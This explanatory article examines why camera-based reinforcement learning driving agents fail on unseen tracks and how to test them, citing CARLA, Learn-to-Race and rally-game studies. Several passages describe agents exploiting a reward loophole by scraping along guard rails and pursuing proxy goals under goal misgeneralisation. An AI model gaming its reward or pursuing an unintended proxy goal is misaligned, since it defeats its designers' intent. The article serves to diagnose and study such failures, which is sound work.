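# Why vision-based reinforcement learning driving agents fail on unseen tracks, and how this relates to goal misgeneralisation

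## Background: how a driving agent learns from images, and two ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. For a vision-based driving agent, the environment is a road or race track, usually simulated, and the main source of information is a camera on the car.

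Vision-based driving agents can be very fast on the tracks they trained on. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) built one that lapped three simulated circuits faster than any human player on record. On an unseen track, one it never drove in training, a similar agent may brake late, hit the barrier or turn the wrong way. These failures can look alike but have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

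### One control step

The rally agent of Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is simple enough to follow through a single step. The game supplies an image of 84 by 84 pixels from the front of the car, together with the car's speed. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to pick out local patterns such as edges, reduces the picture to a list of numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combines those numbers with the speed and the previous action. Out comes a probability for each of 32 commands, such as "steer half left, full throttle" or "brake, wheels straight". The agent picks one command according to these probabilities, the game moves the car, and the next image arrives along with a reward:

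$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle of the road. The agent earns the most reward by driving fast, straight along the road and near its centre. The game calculates $\alpha$ and $d$ from its internal data, and the agent never receives either as an input.

Later agents use the same loop with different settings. Ten times a second, the agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) receives a 64-by-64 image and onboard sensor readings. It outputs a steering change of at most three degrees and a single number for throttle or brake. The loop repeats until the episode (one run of driving) ends. In the simulator that Herman, Francis and colleagues (2021) released with *Learn-to-Race*, an episode ends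 when the car completes its laps, puts two wheels outside the drivable area or makes too little progress.

### Policy, return, actor and critic

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. For a given frame and speed, a policy might assign a probability of 80 per cent to braking and 20 per cent to coasting. The network's weights determine the policy, and they change during training but not during an ordinary test.

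The training algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the agent in effect plans over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At ten steps a second, a factor of 0.95 therefore corresponds to two seconds, and the 0.9896 that Lee and colleagues used corresponds to nearly ten. If the benefit of braking for a hairpin comes only five seconds later, it enters the return at about 8 per cent of its value with a factor of 0.95 and about 59 per cent with 0.9896.

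Many driving agents learn with two networks, or with one network that has two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from the present situation. Suppose the critic's estimate on a straight is 40. The car then brakes earlier than usual, and the rewards of the next few steps plus the critic's new estimate come to 46. The surplus of 6 is called the advantage, and because it is positive, the algorithm makes early braking more likely next time. After training, only the actor is used to drive.

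Because the critic is needed only during training, designers can give it privileged information, meaning data that the car will not have on the road. Lee and colleagues gave their critic 177 points tracing the track's edges over roughly the next six seconds of travel, while the actor had only the image and the onboard sensors. *DriveZero* (2026) takes this separation further by first using reinforcement learning to produce a skilled driver and then training a camera-only network on that driver's behaviour. It does this because learning directly from images requires a great deal of driving, and the simulator has to draw every frame.

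### What the camera leaves out

The camera rarely shows everything that the best action depends on, a condition called partial observability. Vasco and colleagues point out that in a tight corner, the apex (the innermost point of the car's path) and the exit may both be out of view, although the right line depends on both. A single frame also doesn't show how the car is moving, so different commands can suit the same image. Jaritz and colleagues gave their network a memory for this reason.

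Two places can also look the same to the agent but require different actions. For example, a city circuit might have two bends between grey walls that look identical on entry, though one opens out and the other tightens. An agent with memory can learn that the tightening bend is the one after the tunnel. This rule fully solves the problem on that circuit but does not help on a circuit without a tunnel.

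A small set of training tracks creates a less obvious gap in what the agent knows. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain it with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. Training favours map-reading, because the robot has had time to learn the training zoos' maps perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, peeking would have been the better policy. The new map does show where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to read it reliably, so their location is in effect hidden again.

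A blind crest would be the equivalent in driving. The fastest policy on a familiar track takes the crest at full throttle, because lifting off would make every training lap slower. Even perfect optimisation on the training tracks would therefore not teach the agent to lift off, though on an unseen track that caution may be what keeps the car on the road.

### Why a high training score settles so little

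Put as a formula, training on $n$ tracks pushes up the average

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi)$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on track $i$. Nothing in the sum refers to any other track. Two settings of the network's weights can therefore score equally well in training and behave quite differently elsewhere. Which of them training arrives at, according to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, depends on the built-in leanings of the network and on chance, including the random weights from which training began.

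Chance alone can make a large difference to how well a policy drives on an unseen track. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trained a small real car on one layout from three different random initialisations, then tested each policy on a second layout zero-shot (without further training). One policy collided once and beat the baseline's best and mean lap times. The other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the runs. Three runs are too few to show how common such a split is, but they show that success on the first layout did not guarantee success on the second.

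An agent has overfitted when it performs much better on its training tracks than on unseen tracks of the same general kind. In *MetaDrive* (2021), a driving simulator that generates its own maps, agents trained on a single map showed a large gap between the two, and the gap closed as the number of training maps grew. Closing the gap can take many training environments. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents playing a platform game from pixels overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. These figures come from a platform game, so they don't show how many tracks a driving agent needs.

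Generalisation depends on the layout of the training tracks as well as their number. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on one small track could drive all the others, but agents trained on a track made up only of sharp right-angle bends could not drive the rest. In *Formula RL* (2021), which used telemetry instead of images, agents trained on the Michigan track, which has no sharp corners, finished neither of two unseen tracks. Agents trained on the more demanding Aalborg track finished both, though much more slowly than agents trained on those tracks. This result slightly overstates how well the method generalises, because the researchers had selected versions of the Aalborg agent that could complete the unseen tracks.

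### Three ways round an oval

Suppose three policies lap a simple oval with left-hand bends equally fast and earn the same return. The first follows the road edge. The second ignores the camera and replays a memorised sequence of actions, driving straight for eight seconds, turning left for four, and so on. The third steers by the scenery, turning left when a red grandstand fills a certain part of the image. The policies have the same lap times on the oval, but small changes to the environment can reveal how they differ.

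| Policy | Same oval, start line moved 50 m forward | Same oval, new scenery | Unseen track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the road edge | Laps normally | Laps normally | Probably copes with similar left-hand bends; right-hand bends are an open question |
| Replay the sequence | Turns too late and runs off | Laps normally | Runs off at the first bend that does not fit the sequence |
| Steer by the scenery | Laps normally | Misses the bend | Turns at the wrong places, or not at all |

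Even the first policy has a hole in it, since an oval that only turns left gives no practice in turning right.

The oval is a hypothetical example, but there is some evidence that real agents use each of the three strategies. Jaritz and colleagues traced which parts of the image contributed to their agent's choices and found that road edges and curvature had a strong influence across snow, coast and mountain scenery.

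The clearest example of replay comes from old Atari games, which respond identically every time to the same inputs. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which follows the best action sequence found so far. In the game Asterix it scored 6,909, against 3,501 for DQN, a standard neural-network agent. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. The Brute is designed to exploit repetition, so this result does not show that ordinary driving agents memorise whole laps, and any that did would do badly in a racing simulator with some randomness. A milder form of replay is more plausible on a track. *Bad Habits* (2023) introduced the term policy confounding for misleading correlations that arise because the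 agent's own behaviour keeps it on its usual trajectories.

Evidence that agents can steer by scenery comes from the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could reach the full training score, because on familiar levels the time elapsed indicates how far the character has got. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels by about 10 per cent. Clouds and background textures also influenced the agent, presumably because they move backwards as the character advances. Trees and grandstands move similarly across a driver's view.

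### Capability failure, goal misgeneralisation and a bad reward

An agent that fails on an unseen track may have lost its skill, or it may still be skilled but use that skill to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) drew this distinction and gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second case. In one of them, a game agent still moved skilfully but ran past the coin it was supposed to collect.

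**Capability failure** means that the agent no longer acts competently in the new situation. In a hypothetical example, the road-edge policy from the oval reaches its first right-hand hairpin, jerks the steering from side to side and slides the car into the barrier. This driving would not be competent for any other task either.

**Goal misgeneralisation** means that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct. In a hypothetical example, an agent trains only on circuits without a pit lane, where following the left-hand edge always takes it round the circuit. On an unseen track, a pit lane branches off to the left. The car enters it cleanly and at a suitable speed on every lap, yet drives the main circuit without trouble when it starts beyond the turn-off. Following the left edge would then be a proxy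 goal, which earned as much reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as pursuing a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, so the word "goal" need not imply a wish or a plan inside the network.

The same agent can fail in either way, depending on what changes. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. It got stuck in one spot when they flipped its image upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly.

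**Reward misspecification** is a fault in the reward itself, and the agent does what it was rewarded for doing. Jaritz and colleagues tried an earlier reward that depended only on speed and the car's angle to the road, but it did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. Because the rail runs parallel to the road, a car scraping along it still points the right way and earns reward.

Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward helps distinguish this fault from goal misgeneralisation. The slide along the rail scores well, including on the training tracks. The pit-lane car scores poorly under a reward such as $v(\cos\alpha - d)$, because it has left the middle of the circuit. The car in the barrier also scores poorly, however, so distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from capability failure requires evidence from how the car drives.

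The remedy depends on which kind of failure occurred. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its surroundings. A more accurate model should reduce capability failures, but it can make matters worse if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal. Similarly, better car control would help the car that slid into the barrier at the hairpin, but it would make the other car drive down the pit lane faster.

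## Testing an agent on tracks it has not seen

A test on unseen tracks should show how often the agent fails and give some idea why. Both depend on the tester choosing the tracks and the measure before the first lap, because someone who chooses either after seeing the results can make almost any agent look good.

### Choosing the held-out tracks

The safest arrangement uses three sets of tracks. The agent learns on the training tracks, the developers compare versions of it on the validation tracks, and nobody uses the test tracks until the design is final. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used one simulated circuit for each set: Thruxton for training, Anglesey for validation and a Las Vegas course for the test.

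Without a validation set, developers are tempted to keep whichever version of the agent does best on the test tracks, the flaw that inflated the *Formula RL* result. Khanzada and Kwon (2026) avoided this in *Dreaming Across Towns*, which uses CARLA, a city-driving simulator whose maps are called towns. They tested the agent on 20 episodes in the training towns every 10,000 training steps and kept the best version. This prevents the selection from inflating the test result, but the version that drives best on familiar roads may not be the one that transfers best.

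The tester also has to decide where the held-out tracks come from. Many simulators build tracks with a generator, a program that draws random layouts according to fixed rules. New tracks from the same generator show whether the agent can drive that kind of track or only the tracks it trained on. Tracks from elsewhere are a harder test, because a real circuit may have a tighter hairpin than any the generator draws. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for instance, trained image-based agents on generated tracks and tested them on 20 real Formula 1 layouts. An agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so the two scores should be reported separately.

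If the tracks come from a fixed list, as in most commercial games, the tester can hold out the most unusual ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) did this with vehicles in Gran Turismo 7. Its agents trained on roughly 400 typical cars and were tested on the 100 or so most unusual ones, including a pickup truck much heavier than most of the training cars. A tester could rank tracks in the same way by their tightest bend, longest straight, width, gradient and balance of left and right turns. A mirror image of a training track is also easy to add. Its bends have the same radii and its straights the same lengths as the original's, so if the agent fails there, the cause is not a more difficult track.

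### Laps, starting points and seeds

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* showed with three agents that chance alone can determine whether an agent copes with a new layout, so a test should include agents trained from several seeds.

Khanzada and Kwon trained five agents per method and ran each for 60 episodes in every test town. They then treated the trained agent, and not the episode, as the unit of evidence. Their best method reached the goal in 36.6 per cent of episodes in Town03, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points across the five agents. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore

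$$36.6 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.9}{\sqrt{5}} = 36.6 \pm 6.1$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier that statistical tables give for five observations. The interval describes how much the score would move if someone trained the agents again. It does not cover other towns, or even other routes in the same town. All 60 episodes came from six routes, with fixed weather and no other traffic, so many of them were close to repeats.

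Tests should also vary the starting position. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports five-lap races from ten starting positions on each track. Several laps are better than one because a car that starts from a standstill may not reach the first bend at full speed until its second lap.

For a claim about unseen tracks in general, the number of tracks counts for more than the number of laps. Suppose an agent completes all 20 tracks in a test. If its true failure rate on tracks of that kind is $p$, the chance of a perfect record is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would still give a perfect record one time in twenty:

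$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

An agent with no failures on 20 test tracks could still fail on up to about 14 per cent of such tracks, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit below 5 per cent takes 59 tracks without a failure, and lowering it below 1 per cent takes 299. With a single test track the limit is 95 per cent, so the test gives almost no information. The calculation assumes that the tracks are drawn independently from the kind the agent will meet, and 20 laps of one circuit do not meet that condition. A generator can easily supply 299 tracks, but real circuits are scarce.

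### What to measure

**Completion** is the obvious starting point, but a whole lap is a coarse unit. An agent that gets through each of ten segments with a probability of 90 per cent, independently, finishes a clean lap only 35 per cent of the time. Francis and colleagues found that the share of a lap completed from a single start varied too much to be useful, since a lap of Thruxton is 3.8 km long. They counted segments instead:

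$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{segments completed}}{\text{total segments}} \times 100\%$$

After a failure, the car restarts from a standstill at the beginning of the next segment, so it reaches the next bend at a lower speed than it would have in a race. An agent that brakes late may therefore look somewhat better by this measure than it is.

If an agent does not complete a lap, the distance it drives before its first crash is still somewhat informative. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested agents in TORCS, an open-source racing game, with sensor readings as input. Its deep reinforcement learning agents finished none of four unseen tracks but covered between 1.6 and 3.2 km before crashing.

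A low number of collisions per kilometre can be misleading when the agent hardly drives. One of Khanzada and Kwon's experimental variants had no collisions in Town03, but it never reached a goal and its average speed was below 1 km/h. Their standard agent had only 0.02 collisions per kilometre there, but its success rate was 5.3 per cent. In their set-up, an episode ends after one second of continuous driving off the road, so a car that misses a bend may be stopped before it hits a wall.

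Time spent off the track can be measured fully only if the run continues after the car first leaves the track. The original CARLA experiments (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which compared three ways of building a driver, let the car continue after collisions and trips over the pavement, and logged each one. Hit rates from two tests are comparable only if the same events end a run in both.

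Different measures can also rank the same agents in opposite orders. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared three agents trained in CARLA's Town 2 in four unseen towns. The agent with the highest mean success rate (14.3 per cent) had an average collision speed of 10.8 km/h, while the agent with the lowest (5.8 per cent) averaged 4.9 km/h. The choice of the better driver therefore depends on whether the tester cares more about reaching the destination or limiting damage.

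Lap time is hard to interpret on its own, because some tracks are slower than others. The natural comparison is with an agent trained on the same track. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, the agents trained from scratch averaged 7.97 seconds a lap, and the one policy that transferred well averaged 8.37 seconds, about 5 per cent slower. Such comparisons leave out laps the agent failed to finish. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing* accounted for crashes by adding five seconds for each one and putting the car back on the centre line. The size of the penalty is a judgement, and an agent that gains six seconds through risky driving and crashes once still records a better time.

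None of these measures shows why an agent failed. For example, a car that enters a pit lane smoothly and a car that slides into a barrier both count as one incomplete lap. To find the cause, the tester should save the video, the commands, the car's position and the training reward at every step.

### Separating layout from appearance

A new track usually changes both the shape of the road and the look of its surroundings. If the agent fails, either change could be the cause. In a simulator, the tester can vary them one at a time.

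| | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar layout** | Control: the agent should drive as it did in training | A failure points to colours, textures or lighting |
| **New layout** | A failure points to road shapes, or to landmarks that have moved | The ordinary unseen-track test |

The control run is worth doing even though the agent has already driven the training track thousands of times, because conditions can change between training and testing without anyone noticing. In the bottom-left cell, a familiar grandstand beside an unfamiliar bend can mislead an agent that steers by grandstands, so the tester should repeat the run with the landmarks removed.

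Another option is to remove most of the surface appearance from the agent's input. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) gave its agent a segmentation image, which colours each pixel by what it belongs to, such as road, building or car. Brickwork and shadows disappear, but the outlines of buildings remain. If an agent fails with ordinary images but succeeds with segmentation images on the same new track, surface appearance probably caused the failure.

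### A hit rate from the training tracks

The rally agent of Jaritz and colleagues shows how easily a training score can be mistaken for a test result. They trained it in World Rally Championship 6, a commercial game in which animations and lighting vary slightly from run to run. They used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm in which several copies of the agent drive at once and update one shared network. Nine copies of the game ran in parallel on three tracks (snowy, mountainous and coastal) totalling 29.6 km. Training lasted 140 million steps, and the researchers kept two more tracks for testing.

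After training, the agent averaged 72.88 km/h and hit rails and other objects 5.44 times per kilometre. Runs continued after a hit and ended only when the car stopped making progress or went the wrong way. This happened after 0.72 km on average, so each run averaged about four hits. The car also did not take bends on the inside as a racing driver would. The researchers attributed this to a network that "lacks anticipation" and a car that always steered towards the middle of the road.

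All of this describes the three training tracks. The paper reports that the agent could also follow unseen tracks at high speed, and cites this as a sign that it had learned general driving concepts. The only evidence is a video. The paper gives no speed, hit rate or number of runs for those tracks, so readers can't tell whether the agent drove worse there. By the calculation used above for 20 tracks, even a flawless run on each of two tracks would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent. The paper's comparisons of rewards and restart positions also come from training tracks.

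Later papers repeat the hit rate and the remark about anticipation without that distinction. A reader can therefore conclude that the agent failed on unseen tracks, although the researchers' only assessment of its driving on those tracks was favourable.

The hit rate is still informative about how far the agent was from clean driving, even on familiar roads. If hits occurred independently at 5.44 per kilometre, a 5 km lap would contain 27.2 on average, and the chance of a lap with none would be

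$$e^{-5.44 \times 5} = e^{-27.2} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about one in 650 billion. Real hits are unlikely to be independent, since a car that scrapes along a rail may register several in a row. If they came in bursts of five, a lap would contain 5.44 bursts on average and the chance of a clean one would rise to about 1 in 230. For a clean lap nine times out of ten, independent hits would have to be as rare as one every 47 km. The game deserves some of the blame, because according to Jaritz and colleagues even the best human players collide with the scenery.

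The same paper also tested the agent on videos of real roads, where it often produced sensible commands, but these had no effect on the video. On a track, a small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error may be larger. Video tests cannot show whether errors grow this way, so they cannot replace laps in which the agent controls the car.

### CARLA's second town

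Dosovitskiy and colleagues did measure transfer, and they measured the effects of new weather and a new town separately. Their reinforcement learning agent, which also used A3C, trained in Town 1 for 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving, in four kinds of weather. At junctions, a route planner told it whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The test added a second town and two new kinds of weather, with 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set. The figures below are the percentages of episodes in which the agent reached its destination in time.

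| Task | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| One turn | 34 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Any destination | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Any destination, with traffic | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The paper concludes that new weather is easier to handle than a new town. This is clearly true of two of the three systems it tested. One of them, a network trained to imitate human drivers, reached 86 per cent of its destinations in training conditions, 84 per cent in new weather and 40 per cent in the new town. The third system, the reinforcement learning agent, fits the conclusion only when driving straight ahead. On the other tasks, new weather lowered its performance about as much as the new town did.

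The agent's low scores in the training town make its other results hard to interpret. It reached only 14 per cent of its destinations there, so its score had little room to fall in the new town, and with so few episodes the difference between 2 and 4 per cent is meaningless. The straight and one-turn tasks are more informative. Even on these, the scores probably understate the drop in performance, because routes in the new town were roughly half as long and gave the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. The new town also had different buildings and textures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of road layout.

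The agent also generally drove shorter distances between infractions in the new town, with some exceptions. In traffic, it drove 0.42 km between collisions with fixed objects in the training town and 0.23 km in the new one. The distance between collisions with pedestrians fell from 17.8 to 2.55 km. However, the agent strayed into the opposite lane slightly less often in the new town, once every 0.23 km instead of every 0.18 km.

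### Three tracks and a model car

In a cross-test, agents trained on each track drive on every other track, which reveals more than testing one agent on one new track. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* ran a cross-test of two algorithms on a Donkey car, a small self-driving kit with a camera. SAC+VAE compresses each image to 20 numbers and learns from those using soft actor-critic. Dreamer learns a model that predicts what will happen next and trains on those predictions. The car moved at a fixed 0.5 metres per second, and the agent only steered. Each score is the average return over five episodes, as a percentage of the maximum, which corresponds to three full laps. Each cell lists the SAC+VAE score first and the Dreamer score second.

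| Trained on | Tested on Track 1 | Tested on Track 2 | Tested on Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Track 1** | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| **Track 2** | 100 / 100 | 51 / 90 | 95 / 48 |
| **Track 3** (right-angle bends) | 22 / 99 | 22 / 25 | 100 / 100 |

The middle cell shows why the control run matters. The SAC+VAE agent trained on Track 2 managed only 51 per cent there and did far better on tracks it had never driven. The researchers note that the lighting had changed between training and testing. Without the control run, a reader could have attributed a poor score on another track to its layout.

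According to the paper, agents trained on Track 3 could not generalise, and Dreamer generalised better than SAC+VAE. The Dreamer agent trained on Track 3 scored 99 per cent on Track 1, which contradicts the first claim and provides most of the support for the second. Across the six transfers to a new track, Dreamer averaged 79 per cent and SAC+VAE 73 per cent, though SAC+VAE scored much higher than Dreamer when trained on Track 2 and tested on Track 3.

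When the Track 3 agents drove Track 2, the standard deviation over five episodes was only 0.2 per cent of the maximum return, or about two control steps. Because the car's speed was fixed, each agent left the track at nearly the same spot every time, roughly six metres after the start. The five episodes therefore amount to one repeated observation, but they suggest that the agents could not take a particular bend, which is more useful for diagnosis than the average score.

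### An hour of practice in Las Vegas

The Learn-to-Race challenge drew 46 teams. In its final stage, each entry could keep learning for one hour on the Las Vegas track before being scored, so the stage did not test zero-shot driving. The organisers then froze the entry and scored it over three laps, as described in *Learn 2 Rage* by the winning single-camera team (Mares, Podgorski and Reid, 2024). During those laps, the entry received only camera images and the car's speed.

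All eight entries on the single-camera leaderboard for Las Vegas had completed every segment of Thruxton without an infraction, but only five did so on the new track. One entry, xLab_UPenn, had averaged 116 km/h at Thruxton but completed no segment in Las Vegas. The fastest entry at Thruxton dropped from 152 km/h to 45 km/h in Las Vegas, about half the winner's speed there. A perfect score on the training track was therefore a poor predictor of performance on the new one, even with an hour to adapt.

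We can learn less about reinforcement learning from the results than the challenge's purpose suggests, because the leading teams used a network to find the road in the image and then steered with hand-written rules or a planning algorithm. Mares and colleagues had first tried to learn driving directly from images with soft actor-critic, but none of those agents completed the track without an infraction. The agents learned too slowly, partly because the simulator ran only in real time, so the team gave up on the approach. Their account is evidence that such agents were hard to train, but it doesn't show how a well-trained one would have transferred to an unseen track.

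Much of the winning speed also came from knowledge of the track. With the camera alone, the car had to stay slow enough for any bend that might appear, and it averaged 70.9 km/h in Las Vegas. The team then marked zones on the map by hand, according to how hard the car would need to slow down, and adjusted them using evaluation logs. During the practice hour, the team trained a small network to recognise the zones, deliberately overfitting it to the track. The average speed rose to 92.5 km/h. By then the team had made many of its 34 submissions to the Las Vegas leaderboard. Each one returned a score and a log, so the team could gradually learn the track even when the network was not training on it.

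### Measurements from 2026

Khanzada and Kwon made the most careful recent measurement of how a camera-driven car performs on unseen tracks. Their agents, which are related to Dreamer, received a 128-by-128 image from the front of the car. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on six routes in each of two CARLA towns, then drove six routes in each of two other towns without further training.

| Method | Success in Town03 (%) | Success in Town04 (%) |
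|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 5.3 | 33.4 |
| Standard agent, trained on altered images | 29.5 | 80.0 |
| Best method | 36.6 | 85.6 |

The town affected scores more than the choice between the two better methods did. Those methods' scores differ by about 7 points in Town03 and 6 in Town04, while the best method's scores differ by 49 points between the towns. A study that tested only one of these towns would have given a very different impression of how well camera-based agents transfer.

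The middle row shows a surprising result. The researchers kept weather and traffic constant to study road layout, yet randomly changing brightness, contrast, blur and noise during training raised success by 24 points in one town and 47 in the other, without adding any new roads. Each town has its own scenery, so much of the standard agent's difficulty may have come from interpreting unfamiliar images. Altered images may also discourage overfitting of any kind. Giving one of the training towns new textures would help to decide between these explanations.

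Some failures in this test may not be the agent's fault, because it had to reach a particular goal without being told where to turn. At a junction where two directions look equally good, the image does not determine the right action, and a competent driver could fail. The agent would then appear to drive skilfully to the wrong place, as it would under goal misgeneralisation. To tell the two apart, a tester has to give the agent the route or use roads that offer no choice of direction. Closed racetracks mostly avoid the problem.

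The agents' target speed was only 18 km/h, so the results provide little evidence about late braking. The closest recent evidence on racing at speed comes from drones. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained a single policy that flew unseen racetracks in simulation and on real hardware without further training, and also developed a vision-based version of the method. However, drones have no road edge to follow and no tyres that can lose grip.

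*CORAL* (2026) trained an agent in Town05 with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, instead of a camera. The agent reached 99 per cent of its goals there and between 68 and 99 per cent in the seven other towns, with at least 93 per cent in Town03. This shows that a reinforcement learning agent can drive in Town03 without having trained there, so the town's layout alone is less likely to explain the camera agents' low score. The difference in sensors may not fully explain the gap between the LiDAR and camera agents either, because *CORAL* used different routes, a different reward and apparently a single training run.

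## Collisions: what the reward pays for

An agent that collides on an unseen track may collide on every track, because its reward penalises collisions only lightly. The rally agent of Jaritz and colleagues, for example, hit objects 5.44 times per kilometre on its training tracks. The same collision rate on a new track would not show that it had failed to generalise.

### Why a car slides along a guard rail

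The reward that let the rally car slide along the guard rail came from earlier research in the racing game TORCS:

$$R = v\cos\alpha$$

The reward depends only on the car's speed $v$ and its angle $\alpha$ to the road, so pressing against the rail reduces the car's reward only through the speed it loses to friction.

In a bend, that loss can be smaller than the loss from braking. Suppose one car slows to a speed of 15 and takes the bend cleanly, while another enters too fast and scrapes along the outer rail at 20. The first earns 15 per frame and the second earns 20, so training favours scraping the rail.

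The researchers' remedy was to subtract $d$, the distance from the middle of the road:

$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

The paper does not give the units of $d$, so the values below use the reward's scale, on which a car pointing straight along the road earns nothing at $d = 1$. If the rail is at $d = 0.8$, a car grinding along it now earns $20 \times (1 - 0.8) = 4$ per frame, while the clean car in the middle of the road still earns 15.

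*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of comparison as a general test for loopholes. The tester calculates the return of a run that contains the unwanted behaviour and of the same run changed just enough to remove it. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

### Fewer hits and a slower car

Jaritz and colleagues compared the two rewards by training an agent with each on a single track, using a smaller network than their main agent's.

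| Reward | Hits per km | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| $v\cos\alpha$ | 9.2 | 106.3 |
| $v(\cos\alpha - d)$ | 2.3 | 91.4 |

At these speeds, the agent without the distance penalty hit something about every 4 seconds, and the agent with the penalty about every 17 seconds. Both drove on the track they had trained on, so the difference comes from the reward rather than a new layout.

Slower driving may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Average speed fell by only 14 per cent, so hits per kilometre would have to rise with roughly the ninth power of average speed for speed alone to explain a fourfold drop. Average speed is a crude measure, though, because a car's speed on entering a bend matters more than its speed on the straights.

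The researchers also tried two rewards that take the road's width $w$ into account. One of them subtracts nothing until the car leaves the road:

$$R = v\big(\cos\alpha - \max(d - 0.5w,\ 0)\big)$$

The other replaces the sudden onset of the penalty with a smooth curve. Both led to far fewer hits than $v\cos\alpha$, although the sudden-onset version did worst of the three rewards that use distance. An agent can therefore learn to avoid many collisions without a reward for staying in the exact middle of the road.

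In a separate experiment, Jaritz and colleagues limited the trained agent's speed, and it collided with obstacles and left the road much less often. They also estimated the hit rate under realistic limits, using the design speed of each stretch of road, which they calculated from its curvature and banking. The agent evidently steered well enough to avoid many of the obstacles it hit at full speed. But a slower car also has more time to correct mistakes, so the experiment does not show that the agent had learned to avoid those obstacles when driving fast.

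The paper presents the speed-limit experiment under the heading of generalisation, but the results are for "the three tracks", apparently the training tracks. They therefore show how the agent copes with a new speed and not whether it can drive on an unseen track.

### What it costs to leave the middle

The distance penalty removes the incentive to slide along the rail but creates a new one. For a car pointing along the road at a speed of 25, the reward per frame is:

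| Position | $v\cos\alpha$ | $v(\cos\alpha - d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road, $d = 0$ | 25 | 25 |
| Off-centre, $d = 0.4$ | 25 | 15 |

A racing driver approaches a bend from the outside, cuts to the inside and moves back out, because a wider arc allows a higher speed. The distance penalty lowers the agent's reward on this line, so the agent has to gain enough speed to make up for the loss. At $d = 0.4$, it would have to drive at $25 / 0.6 \approx 41.7$, or 67 per cent faster, to earn the same reward.

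Few bends allow a 67 per cent gain in speed. The highest speed at which the tyres can hold a bend grows with the square root of its radius, so this gain needs an arc with about 2.8 times the radius. In a 180-degree hairpin, the widest arc roughly follows the outer edge of the road. If the middle of the road has a radius of 15 m and the outer edge 19 m, the car can go only about 13 per cent faster on the outer edge. If its average $d$ on that line were 0.4, its reward per frame would fall by about a third.

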